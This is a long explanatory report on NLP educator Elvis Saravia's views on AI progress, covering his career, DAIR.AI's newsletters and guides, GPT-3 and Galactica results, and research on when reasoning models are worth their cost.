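# Elvis Saravia's Views on AI Progress, Reasoning Models and Hype

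## Who Elvis Saravia is and where he states his views

Elvis Saravia is a researcher and teacher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that tries to make computers handle human language. He co-founded DAIR.AI, which publishes guides and courses for people who build software with artificial intelligence, and he has written about progress in the field since at least 2019. Much of his recent writing is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People can use LLMs for many language tasks, from translation to writing code, and the best-known product built on one is ChatGPT.

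Saravia tends to state his opinions of these models in passing, in a sentence or two of a newsletter or tutorial that mostly describes someone else's work. Readers have to separate his own views from his descriptions of that work.

### Career

Saravia took a first degree at the University of Belize, then a master's and a doctorate at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, finishing the doctorate in 2019. His doctorate was in information systems and applications, though the instructor biography on DAIR.AI's *Course curriculum* page describes it as computer science with a specialism in NLP and language models.

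In 2019, before finishing his doctorate, Saravia gave an afternoon tutorial on deep learning for NLP at PyCon, the conference for users of the programming language Python. PyCon's speaker biography, *Elvis Saravia*, describes him as a doctoral candidate "interested in building empathetic AI technologies" who had spoken at research and developer conferences and was a top writer on the blogging site Medium.

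He was an education architect at Elastic, which makes search software, and wrote technical courses on its products. He then moved to Meta AI, where his title was technical product marketing manager, according to the speaker biography in Akkio's *Mastering Sales Forecasting with Predictive AI*. He supported and advised FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, along with the teams behind PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and Papers with Code, a site that matched machine-learning papers with the code that implements them. DAIR.AI also credits him with co-creating Galactica, Meta's language model for science.

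Saravia has contributed to a large model, but much of his work has been explaining technology to the people who use it, which is probably why his commentary leans practical.

In 2019 PyCon described DAIR.AI as "a popular publication" and Saravia as its founder and editor. In *Become a sponsor to Elvis Saravia*, a 2024 page on the code-sharing site GitHub, Saravia wrote that he led DAIR.AI and called it a community effort to democratise AI research and education. By mid-2026 its home page, *Empowering AI Builders & Creators*, advertised a paid academy and a set of AI tools. One course, on Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, cost $799. Saravia therefore sells training in some of the skills whose importance he assesses.

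DAIR.AI and the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research (DAIR) Institute are different organizations. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community Rooted AI Research*, Timnit Gebru founded the DAIR Institute to counter Big Tech's influence on AI.

### The basic concepts

An LLM gets its general abilities from a long first round of training on text. Developers can then adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training on examples of that task. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few examples into the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model follows their pattern without being changed. Researchers compare models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks have a well-known weakness called contamination. If the test questions were in the training data,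 a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

A model often does better on a hard problem when it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Early on, users had to ask for these steps in the prompt. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to produce a chain of thought before answering without being asked. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. Users can switch extended thinking on or off in a hybrid reasoning model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

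Thinking for longer makes a model slower and more expensive to run. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training, and researchers look for ways to use it well. AlphaOne, a method that DAIR.AI summarised in *The week of Jun 2* (2025), inserts "wait" into a model's chain of thought to make it think longer, and later cuts the thinking off so that the model answers.

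In tool calling, a model sends structured requests to outside software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An agent is a system in which a model plans and takes several steps, usually with tools, to complete a task. Prompt engineering means designing and testing the instructions given to a model. Context engineering extends this to everything the model receives when it runs: instructions, documents, the results of tool calls and any memory of earlier work.

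Saravia (2025), in *Context Engineering Guide*, described a research assistant he had built for himself that makes these distinctions easier to see. Several agents share the work. The first is a planner, which takes a question such as what the latest developer news from OpenAI is, and splits it into two searches. For each search it must supply a query, a type of source, a date range and a priority from 1 to 5. The one-line instruction to act as a research planner is where many developers would stop, in his view. He added the format of the answer, with an example, and a small function that supplies today's date, because a model that does not know the date can only guess what "last week" means. He also spelled out the priority scale, since the model might otherwise have preferred 1 to 10. (His instructions asked for a whole number. In the sample output he printed, the model gave one search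 a priority of 1.2.)

### Where he writes

The NLP Newsletter is the oldest of the outlets that matter for Saravia's views. He revived it in January 2020, by his account after numerous requests, to keep readers up to date "without taking too much time from your busy day". Issues cover new papers, tools, datasets, courses and ethical questions, with a few sentences on each item and an occasional comment from him.

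The weekly paper lists have been the largest body of text since 2023. Each week DAIR.AI picks about ten papers and writes a paragraph or less on most of them. DAIR.AI says the academy's version, *AI Papers of the Week*, started in April 2023 and covered 1,760 papers in 176 weekly issues up to the week of 17–23 August 2026. The GitHub version, *Top ML Papers of the Week*, starts in the first week of January 2023. DAIR.AI advertises the lists as "every paper worth reading in AI", but ten papers a week is too few for that to be literally true.

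Saravia emails the same picks and summaries through the AI Newsletter, which he publishes on Substack under the name "elvis". Reletter's directory entry, *AI Newsletter*, describes it as a weekly digest of papers, tools, news and best practices, and the home of a second series, AI Agents Weekly.

The Prompt Engineering Guide is a free reference work open to outside contributors. Saravia introduced it as a collection of learning material for practitioners and developers. It began with techniques for writing prompts and now also covers agents and context engineering. Two paid courses accompany it, and DAIR.AI names Saravia as the instructor for both on *Prompt Engineering Courses*.

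The remaining sources are the DAIR.AI blog and his X account, @omarsar0. The blog carries longer articles under his own name, which are the best source for his views on agents and prompting in 2025. On X he posts shorter remarks and recommendations, such as a January 2020 list of his favourite NLP and machine-learning books. Most entries in the GitHub paper lists link to both the paper and a post on X, from his account or another.

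### Telling his views from his summaries

Some pages are easy to attribute to Saravia. The January 2020 newsletter carries only his name and uses "I" throughout. One item covers a paper in which DeepMind, Google's AI lab, evaluated a breast cancer screening system. Saravia first reported the researchers' claim that the system surpassed human experts. He then gave his own view, writing that whether current systems could really do this was "still up for debate" and that critics had kept objecting to how researchers evaluate them.

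By the thirteenth issue, later that year, it is harder to tell which words are Saravia's. Saravia (2020) has his name and photograph at the top, but it is written as "we" and includes thanks to Keshaw Singh and Manikandan Sivanesan for "significantly contributing" to it. The issue includes a respectful account of a paper by the linguists Emily M. Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning from it. Any of the three contributors could have written that account, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Saravia's position on whether language models understand anything.

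The guide has the same problem on a larger scale. Its suggested citation, Saravia (2022), *Prompt Engineering Guide*, lists no co-author. But in *About*, DAIR.AI calls the guide its own project and invites readers to use the edit buttons, so one or more volunteers may have written any given paragraph. Other DAIR.AI pages have no byline. One of these, *Welcome to DAIR Academy*, argues that keeping up with AI takes hands-on practice as well as reading papers, a view Saravia may well share.

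Only statements that Saravia signs and makes in the first person count as his views here. This report attributes unsigned advice from DAIR.AI to the guide or page where it appears, and passages in a co-written newsletter to the newsletter. A summary of someone else's paper is evidence only that he thought the paper worth reading. This rule will sometimes exclude a sentence that he wrote and believes, but that seems a smaller error than crediting him with the opinions of the authors he recommends.

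Dates also need some care, because AI changes a lot in a few months. DAIR.AI's blog dates the context engineering article to 24 December 2025, but the sample output in it has timestamps from late June, so Saravia probably wrote much of it about six months before the listed date.

The rule matters most for the paper lists, as the first entry for the week of 2–8 June 2025 shows. It covers "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. According to the entry in *The week of Jun 2*, the researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The entry has no byline, no "I" and no verdict on whether the paper is right.

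Readers could still read an opinion into the entry because the title is provocative and it comes first in the list, though DAIR.AI does not present the order as a ranking. The summary also states as fact that conventional mathematics benchmarks "suffer from contamination and lack structure". This restates the researchers' reason for using puzzles, but out of context it could sound like Saravia's own view of AI testing.

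The paper's conclusion was also disputed. Shojaee and colleagues had found that the models' performance collapsed once a puzzle passed a certain complexity, and they interpreted this as a built-in limit of chain-of-thought reasoning. Within the month, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) replied in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the finding was compelling but that artefacts of the experiment undermined the conclusion. Treating the June entry as an endorsement would therefore assign Saravia a position in this dispute that he had not stated.

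DAIR.AI's list for the same week also included papers with more favorable results for reasoning models. AlphaOne reported better accuracy from controlling how long a model thinks. OpenThoughts3 reported that small reasoning models trained with its recipe beat comparable open ones on mathematics, code and science. If listing a paper meant agreeing with it, Saravia would have believed in a single week both that machine reasoning was an illusion and that it was progressing well.

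## What he wrote about GPT-3, and the Galactica model he worked on

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and the NLP Newsletter covered the model twice that summer, in its twelfth and fourteenth issues. As with the thirteenth issue, neither account can safely be attributed to Saravia alone, but they show how he and his collaborators presented GPT-3 to readers when it was new. Two years later he and eight co-authors published Galactica, which had a much rougher reception.

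### GPT-3 and common sense

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much larger LLM, GPT-3, could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), at least ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They did not fine-tune it. In the few-shot tests, they typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, then compared GPT-3's answers with those of models that other teams had fine-tuned for the task.

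In the twelfth issue of his newsletter, Saravia wrote that GPT-3 did very well on a variety of tasks but fell short on those that needed some common-sense reasoning. The scores Brown and colleagues reported support only part of this assessment.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Answer common-sense questions about the physical world | 82.8% | 79.4% |
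| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending to a story or set of instructions | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| ANLI (three rounds) | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 36.8%, 34.0%, 40.2% | 73.8%, 50.7%, 48.3% |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The HellaSwag results fit the newsletter's summary. GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned model by about six points, and people score 95.6% on the same questions. It trailed fine-tuned models by more on two sets of science questions that Brown and colleagues grouped under common sense. It scored 51.5% against 78.5% on the harder part of ARC, and 65.4% against 87.2% on OpenBookQA. Brown's team also noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

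PIQA is an exception, because GPT-3 beat every earlier model on it. Brown and colleagues marked that result with an asterisk because they had found that 29% of the test examples overlapped with text in the training data, and that GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the overlapping questions were easier rather than memorised, though they couldn't prove it. Even three points lower, GPT-3 would have roughly matched the previous best. It also came close to the best model on COPA, a test of common sense about cause and effect.

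GPT-3's worst scores in the table are on ANLI and WiC. Random guessing would get about a third of ANLI and half of WiC right. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC, but none worked well. They noted that GPT-3 seemed weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that this might be because it reads only from left to right. Some ANLI questions do call for common sense, but deciding whether "outfitter" means the same thing in two sentences, as WiC requires, depends mostly on vocabulary and context. It would have been more accurate to write that GPT-3 was uneven on common sense and weakest at comparing sentences.

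The twelfth issue's writers also thought that, since GPT-3 often needed no fine-tuning, people might at some point extend such models to new and more complex tasks without collecting labelled datasets. Results on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, were good evidence for this. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, against 69.0 for BERT-Large, an older, smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. However, the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, and Brown and colleagues pointed out that few-shot learning still needs a small amount of task data.

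The forecast has held up well for users, who now routinely give an LLM a new task with only an instruction. But developers kept using labelled data, and the Galactica team later trained its model on a good deal of it.

### Safety, hype and what tests measure

By August 2020 a few developers had access to GPT-3 and were posting what they had built with it. In the newsletter's fourteenth issue, Saravia and contributors Singh and Sivanesan pointed readers to a website generator and a tool that writes regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They saw "huge potential" for real-world applications, but thought it unclear whether such applications were safe or how developers should deal with the prejudices that models pick up from the open internet.

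A later item refers to "Elvis" in the third person, so someone else probably drafted at least part of the issue. Still, Saravia published both the enthusiasm and the doubt under his name.

The same item recommended an essay from Page Street Labs on how to read the excitement. Delip Rao (2020), in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, sorted people along two axes: how much direct experience they have of a technology, and whether they are talking it up or down. This gives four quadrants:

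- **Experienced and positive.** These include the technology's creators, inventors who see uses for it, and a few people who understand something about it that others have missed. Rao thought they were worth listening to, with some allowance for overreach.
- **Inexperienced and positive.** Here he put investors, futurists, people thrilled to build their first app, and people showing off their early access. Their excitement carries some information about demand but little about the technology's limits.
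- **Inexperienced and negative.** Rao's advice on cynics and contrarians was to ignore them.
- **Experienced and negative.** Some of these people have seen similar promises fail before, and their knowledge makes them hard to dismiss. Others are too attached to their own earlier work to notice what has changed.

Some people claimed at the time that GPT-3 would be the next Bitcoin in terms of value creation. Rao called this absurd when discussing investors, who fell in the inexperienced and positive quadrant. He argued that a tool that is easy for everyone to use brings more competition, and that a business's other strengths matter more than its access to the tool.

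Rao's scheme classifies speakers, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular claim is true. In one of his own examples, an expert who called GPT-3 "just another language model" would fall in the experienced and negative quadrant, yet Rao thought that expert was wrong. The newsletter fairly summarizes the essay as saying that most of the useful signals come from people with knowledge or experience, but it leaves out this complication.

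It also leaves out Rao's warning that many of the demonstration videos used cherry-picked results, and his advice to treat them as an upper bound on what the technology could do. The issue showcased demonstrations without that caveat. Rao also mentioned that GPT-3 could fail at something as simple as reversing a string of characters. Brown and colleagues' figures support this, as GPT-3 got 0.44% of reversed words right even with 100 examples in the prompt.

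The issue also includes a report of a panel on how much developers of conversational AI should know about machine learning and linguistics. The speakers were Vladimir Vlasov, Thomas Wolf, Anna Rogers and Emily Bender, the linguist whose argument about form and meaning the newsletter had covered in its previous issue. According to the report, they broadly agreed that language models achieved remarkable results on some tasks, but that researchers were not running the right tests to learn how well the models handled language. It was very hard to tell which aspects of language a model had captured, and the field needed more standard evaluation methods.

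That was the panel's view as the newsletter summarised it. Saravia may well have agreed, since he had made a related point himself in January 2020, when he doubted the claim that an AI system had outperformed experts at breast cancer screening. The report also includes the point that building creative applications with a model doesn't mean language modelling is solved, but it isn't clear whether a panellist or a newsletter writer made it.

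### Galactica and its working memory

The August issue also announced a DAIR.AI project to extract insights from 1.7 million scholarly articles, which the preprint site arXiv had just released as a dataset. The plan included an open-source search tool to help people find trends in research. By November 2022 Saravia was working at Meta AI on a more ambitious project with the same goal.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) began *Galactica* with the complaint that scientists can't keep up with the literature. Search engines point to papers, but people still have to combine what is in them. The team wanted a model that could store scientific knowledge, reason about it, and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. Saravia endorsed the general aim himself. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* quoted him calling the model "the first step toward our vision to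 organize science", by turning information into useful knowledge. The nine authors made the paper's detailed claims jointly.

The largest version of Galactica had 120 billion parameters. Its training data was small for the time, at about 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the team had chosen it carefully. About 48 million papers made up 83% of it, and the rest included code, reference works, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The team also rewrote existing labelled datasets as text and added them to the training data, so that the model would handle common tasks without users having to fine-tune it on labelled data of their own.

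Galactica's most forward-looking feature was a way of getting the model to write out its intermediate steps. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, which is why a chain of thought helps. In 2022 users had to find a prompt that produced one, and often had to fill some of the available space with examples. Taylor and colleagues also saw a problem in the training data, because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook solution may skip the arithmetic that its author did mentally, so a model can't learn those steps from it.

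Their remedy was a "work" token, a marker placed before and after the working for a problem. They assembled 21,543 problems with worked solutions between these markers, some from existing collections and some generated from templates, and added them to the training data. One example in the paper asks how much extra force it takes to lift a needle 35 mm long off the surface of water. The model writes down the formula for surface tension, force divided by length, and doubles the needle's length because the water pulls along both sides. It rearranges the formula to get 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035), then writes a short program to do the multiplication. The answer is 0.0051 newtons. An ordinary computer could run the program, but the team didn't use this option in its experiments.

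The results for the token were mixed. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the largest Galactica model scored 35.8% without it and 41.3% with it. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, scored 35.7%. The 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica also improved with the token, from 29.9% to 37.1%, but the two smaller versions that the team tested got slightly worse. The largest model's score rose from 38.1% to 54.2% in elementary mathematics but fell from 33% to 27% in abstract algebra.

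On MATH, a set of harder problems, Galactica scored 16.6% with the token and 20.4% with the method the token was meant to improve on, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt containing five examples. Both scores beat the 8.8% of Google's PaLM, which was more than four times as large, but Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned for mathematics, reached 33.6%. Training a model to write out its steps would return in a much stronger form in the reasoning models of 2024. Galactica's version was an early attempt that used about 9 million tokens of examples, and the team thought there was a lot of room to improve.

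Galactica recalled technical facts better than GPT-3. It correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3 at the time. It also set a record of 77.6% on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, although the team had included that test's training examples in Galactica's training data.

Two other results look more important in hindsight. When the team removed a citation from a real paper and asked Galactica to fill it in, the largest model named the right source 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best conventional search method. This was a real advance, but the model was still wrong nearly two times out of three. Some of its wrong answers may have been real and relevant papers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Galactica scored 26%. That was better than the other models in the comparison,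 but the team acknowledged that it was low.

### The withdrawn demo

Meta released Galactica with a public demo website, then took the demo down within days. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* puts the withdrawal two days after the release, while other accounts put it at three. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, confirmed on Twitter on 17 November 2022 that the demo was offline. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* (2022) reproduces his post.

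The main complaint was that Galactica made things up. A news article excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (2022) described fake papers, some of them attributed to real authors, and an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space. The article's author pointed out that anyone can tell the bears entry is made up, but that invention is harder to detect in a subject the reader doesn't know. Critics in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* were concerned about the "supreme overconfidence" with which it gave wrong answers. Others feared for the scientific record, and AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* quoted a warning about "an era of deep scientific fakes".

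Some researchers objected to the whole idea. As quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science*, they argued that people look for information in a social setting and for many different purposes, and that matching and generating text cannot replace all of that. This objection would apply even to a model that made far fewer mistakes, but much less to the search tool that DAIR.AI had proposed in 2020, which would have sent readers to existing papers.

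LeCun defended the model. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, he compared Galactica to driver assistance because it wouldn't write a paper for you but would make writing one much easier. The comparison has a weakness, because a user who doesn't know the literature can't see a false reference the way a driver can see the car drift out of its lane. LeCun also blamed critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for the loss of the demo. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, replied that Meta had decided to remove it.

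A year later Ross Taylor, the project's research lead according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, explained what had gone wrong. In the version that Willison (2023) posted, Taylor said his team of eight, about a tenth the size of other LLM teams, was overstretched and "lost situational awareness at launch". They had released a base model, without the further training that makes a chatbot more careful, and had not checked the demo. They wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, and trusted that four disclaimers about made-up answers would be enough. Taylor complained that journalists had tested the model outside its domain, but conceded that "we should have known better".

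The complaint about journalists is fair for the bears in space, but attributing invented papers to real scientists is a failure at the job the team had built Galactica to do. The team had also seen the danger. In the paper's section on future work, Taylor and colleagues wrote that users need assurance that a model's output is correct, and called a layer of verification "critical for production applications". As a co-author, Saravia shares responsibility for that paper. The regrets about the launch are Taylor's and are not evidence of what Saravia thought about it.

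## What he and DAIR.AI say about reasoning models

Galactica's "work" token was an early attempt to train a model to write out its steps. By 2025 several companies sold models that did so by default, and developers had to decide when the extra steps were worth the money. DAIR.AI gives its advice in the *Reasoning LLMs Guide*, a page of its Prompt Engineering Guide. The page is undated but probably from around mid-2025, since it lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as popular reasoning models and cites an Apple paper from June 2025. It also has no byline, so its remarks on o3 and DeepSeek-R1 can't be attributed to Saravia himself.

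### Where thinking is worth paying for

DAIR.AI says that more thinking time usually improves a reasoning model's performance. But it tells developers to use these models only in the parts of an application that involve heavy reasoning, and to build the application in separate modules so they can see which parts those are.

The guide suggests using reasoning models for planning, where the model breaks a question into searches, as the planner does in Saravia's research assistant. It also suggests using them to judge an application's output and write feedback, which the system uses to improve the prompt before the next round. Other suggested uses are debugging large codebases and synthesising scientific literature.

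Research supports both the enthusiasm and the restraint. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on tests of varying difficulty. The table shows its results for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an ordinary model that specialises in mathematics.

| Test | Ordinary model: accuracy | Average tokens | Reasoning model: accuracy | Average tokens |
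|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary-school word problems) | 96.3% | 213 | 96.9% | 742 |
| MATH500 (high-school competition problems) | 86.8% | 593 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 46.5% | 812 | 59.6% | 3,228 |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 23.3% | 1,205 | 46.7% | 9,481 |

On the elementary problems, QwQ used three and a half times as many tokens to gain 0.6 percentage points. On AIME24 it used nearly eight times as many and doubled the score. The two models differ in size and training, so thinking may not account for the whole gap.

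*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests models on both easy and hard questions, reports a similar pattern. GPT-4o, which doesn't think before answering, got 95.3% of the easy questions right but only 9.8% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off got 97.4% and 32.1%.

### Thinking off, then low, medium and high

With a hybrid model, a developer can follow this advice without switching models. In the guide's procedure, the developer starts with thinking off, looks at the responses, and may also try asking for a chain of thought in the prompt. If the responses contain mistakes or seem shallow, and more analysis seems likely to help with the task, the developer turns thinking on at low effort and checks again. The developer moves to medium effort, and then to high, only if the previous setting wasn't enough. For problems with style or format, DAIR.AI suggests adding examples to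 the prompt.

As a made-up example of how much this order can save, suppose an application receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 need thinking. A plain answer takes 500 tokens and a thinking answer takes 5,000.

- **Thinking on every request:** 1,000 × 5,000 = 5,000,000 tokens.
- **Plain answers first, then thinking for the 100 that fail:** (1,000 × 500) + (100 × 5,000) = 1,000,000 tokens.

The second approach uses a fifth of the tokens. At these token counts, it uses fewer than the first unless 90% or more of the requests need thinking.

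The sum doesn't include finding the 100 failures, which is the hard part. If a checking model used 500 tokens on each plain answer, the total would rise to 1,500,000, and any failure it missed would still reach the user. The sum is also right only if thinking fixes every failure, and it doesn't count the time some users wait for a second answer. A developer could instead try to predict which requests need thinking. A perfect predictor would bring the total to 950,000 tokens plus those it used itself, and nobody would wait twice. Choosing a setting for just one component is easier, since checking a sample of answers by hand may be enough.

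### The guide's six limitations

| Limitation | The problem | DAIR.AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Output quality | Mixed languages, repetition, inconsistent answers and formatting faults | Follow the prompting advice for the model, and avoid ambiguous or unnecessary instructions |
| Instruction-following | Asking for a chain of thought can make a model worse at following instructions | Avoid asking for one, or try examples, self-review or selective reasoning |
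| Over- and underthinking | Too much or too little thinking for the task | Be specific about the task and output, and send only complex subtasks to a reasoning model |
| Cost | Much higher than for ordinary chat models | Track token use and evaluate the responses |
| Latency | Slow responses, sometimes with irrelevant content | Write shorter prompts, use faster models, and display the answer as the model writes it |
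| Tool calling | Possible trouble with parallel calls in o3, and weak tool use in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models without special training | None |

The research on instruction-following and overthinking is more complicated than the guide's short entries suggest.

### Asking for a chain of thought

DAIR.AI's guide tells users of reasoning models not to ask for step-by-step thinking, and to keep instructions simple and direct. Its evidence comes from *When Thinking Fails* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), who tested 15 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. The researchers ran the models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and measured the share of constraints each met.

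On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when the prompt asked for reasoning. Meta's Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. All the models did worse on ComplexBench.

Li and colleagues read the answers to find out why. Reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual requirements such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and exceeded a word limit, or added an explanation the instructions had forbidden. They also measured how much weight the models gave to the words stating the constraints while writing an answer. The weight was lower after reasoning, which may explain part of the decline.

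Most of these were ordinary models, though, and the guide's warning is about reasoning models. The most direct evidence for the warning comes from two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which lost about three and six points on IFEval when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Built-in thinking lowered scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with thinking off and 90.2% with it on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Both gaps were under one point on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons were not fully controlled.

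The study is therefore weak evidence that built-in thinking harms instruction-following. It is better evidence against asking a hybrid model for a chain of thought while thinking is off, which the guide allows. Even then, the drop can be small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 2.8 on ComplexBench.

The guide lists the study's four remedies without saying how well they worked. The first, including examples in the prompt, lowered the IFEval scores of all four Llama models by a further 22 to 33 points. Asking a model to review its own answer worked well for stronger models, and raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 84.3% to 88.3%. The most reliable remedy was a separate classifier that decides when to reason. It raised Llama-3-8B's score to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model had scored without reasoning.

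### Overthinking and underthinking

According to the guide, reasoning models tend to overthink or underthink when the prompt is poor, and developers can help by being very specific. The example in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper suggests that prompts are only part of the problem, because a model can overthink even a very clear question. When the researchers asked QwQ to add 2 and 3, it reached 5 within 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving 13 solutions in all, some of them using binary and Roman numerals.

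Chen and colleagues measured the waste by dividing the tokens a model used to reach its first correct answer by the total it produced. In this case that is 39/901, or 4.3%. They averaged the ratio over all the questions in a test, counting a question as zero if the model never got it right. QwQ scored 41.9% on the elementary problems and 52.3% on MATH500. When a model reached the correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

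The researchers reduced the waste through further training. They had QwQ answer each training problem ten times and discarded the wrong answers. They then cut each correct answer down to its first correct solution plus a second one as a check, and trained the model to prefer these shortened answers to its longest ones.

On MATH500, the average answer shrank from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, while accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.8%. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 48.6%, but these figures give 44.7%. The higher number matches the result for the elementary problems, where the average fell from 742 tokens to 382. On AIME24, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Some of the checking seems useful, because a version of the training that kept only the first correct solution lowered accuracy on MATH500 by two points.

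A Bluesky account linked to Saravia's newsletter shared this study. Its description of another paper nearly matches an entry in *AI Papers of the Week*, so the account is probably his or DAIR.AI's.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes the opposite of overthinking. On hard competition problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 often abandoned a promising approach too early, and they switched approaches more often in answers that turned out to be wrong. DAIR.AI suggests sending only complex subtasks to a reasoning model. This would prevent much overthinking, but it would not stop a model from abandoning a promising approach too soon on a complex problem.

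### Apple's puzzles

The guide's reference list also includes Apple's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, again without a verdict. The paper compares models with and without thinking on puzzles of varying difficulty. The plain models did as well or better on easy versions and used fewer tokens, while thinking helped at medium difficulty. Both kinds of model collapsed on the hardest versions. As the reasoning models approached that point, they used fewer tokens for thinking, although they had tokens left. Even giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

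The results for easy and medium puzzles support the guide's advice about where to use thinking. Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer argued that the set-up made the collapse inevitable. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and they estimated about eight tokens per move. Thirteen discs therefore need 8,191 moves and about 65,500 tokens, but the models could produce only 64,000. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 without a mistake only 44% of the time.

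Khan's team also tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat. Without tools, the model failed with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with twenty pairs. GPT-4o had the same tool but produced an invalid solution at that size.

The token limit can't explain every failure. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *The Illusion of Thinking*, models could make more than 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed after four moves in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes far fewer tokens. Apple's result seems sound for models working without tools, but Khan's reply shows that it is a poor guide to what models can do with tools, which is mostly what developers need to know. The guide's opening example is a request for a model to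 add up the first 50 prime numbers by writing and running a Python program.

### Which limitations have aged

The entry on tool calling is the most outdated. Evidence for this comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and the models work on them as agents with tools.

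In August 2025, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its results, with a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had by then added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models could hardly have made this progress if they still had serious trouble calling tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models,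 which fits the guide's optimism about thinking.

The guide also said reasoning models needed to get better at making decisions, and this criticism is less dated. Newsroom America reported that METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that projections based on METR's measure greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

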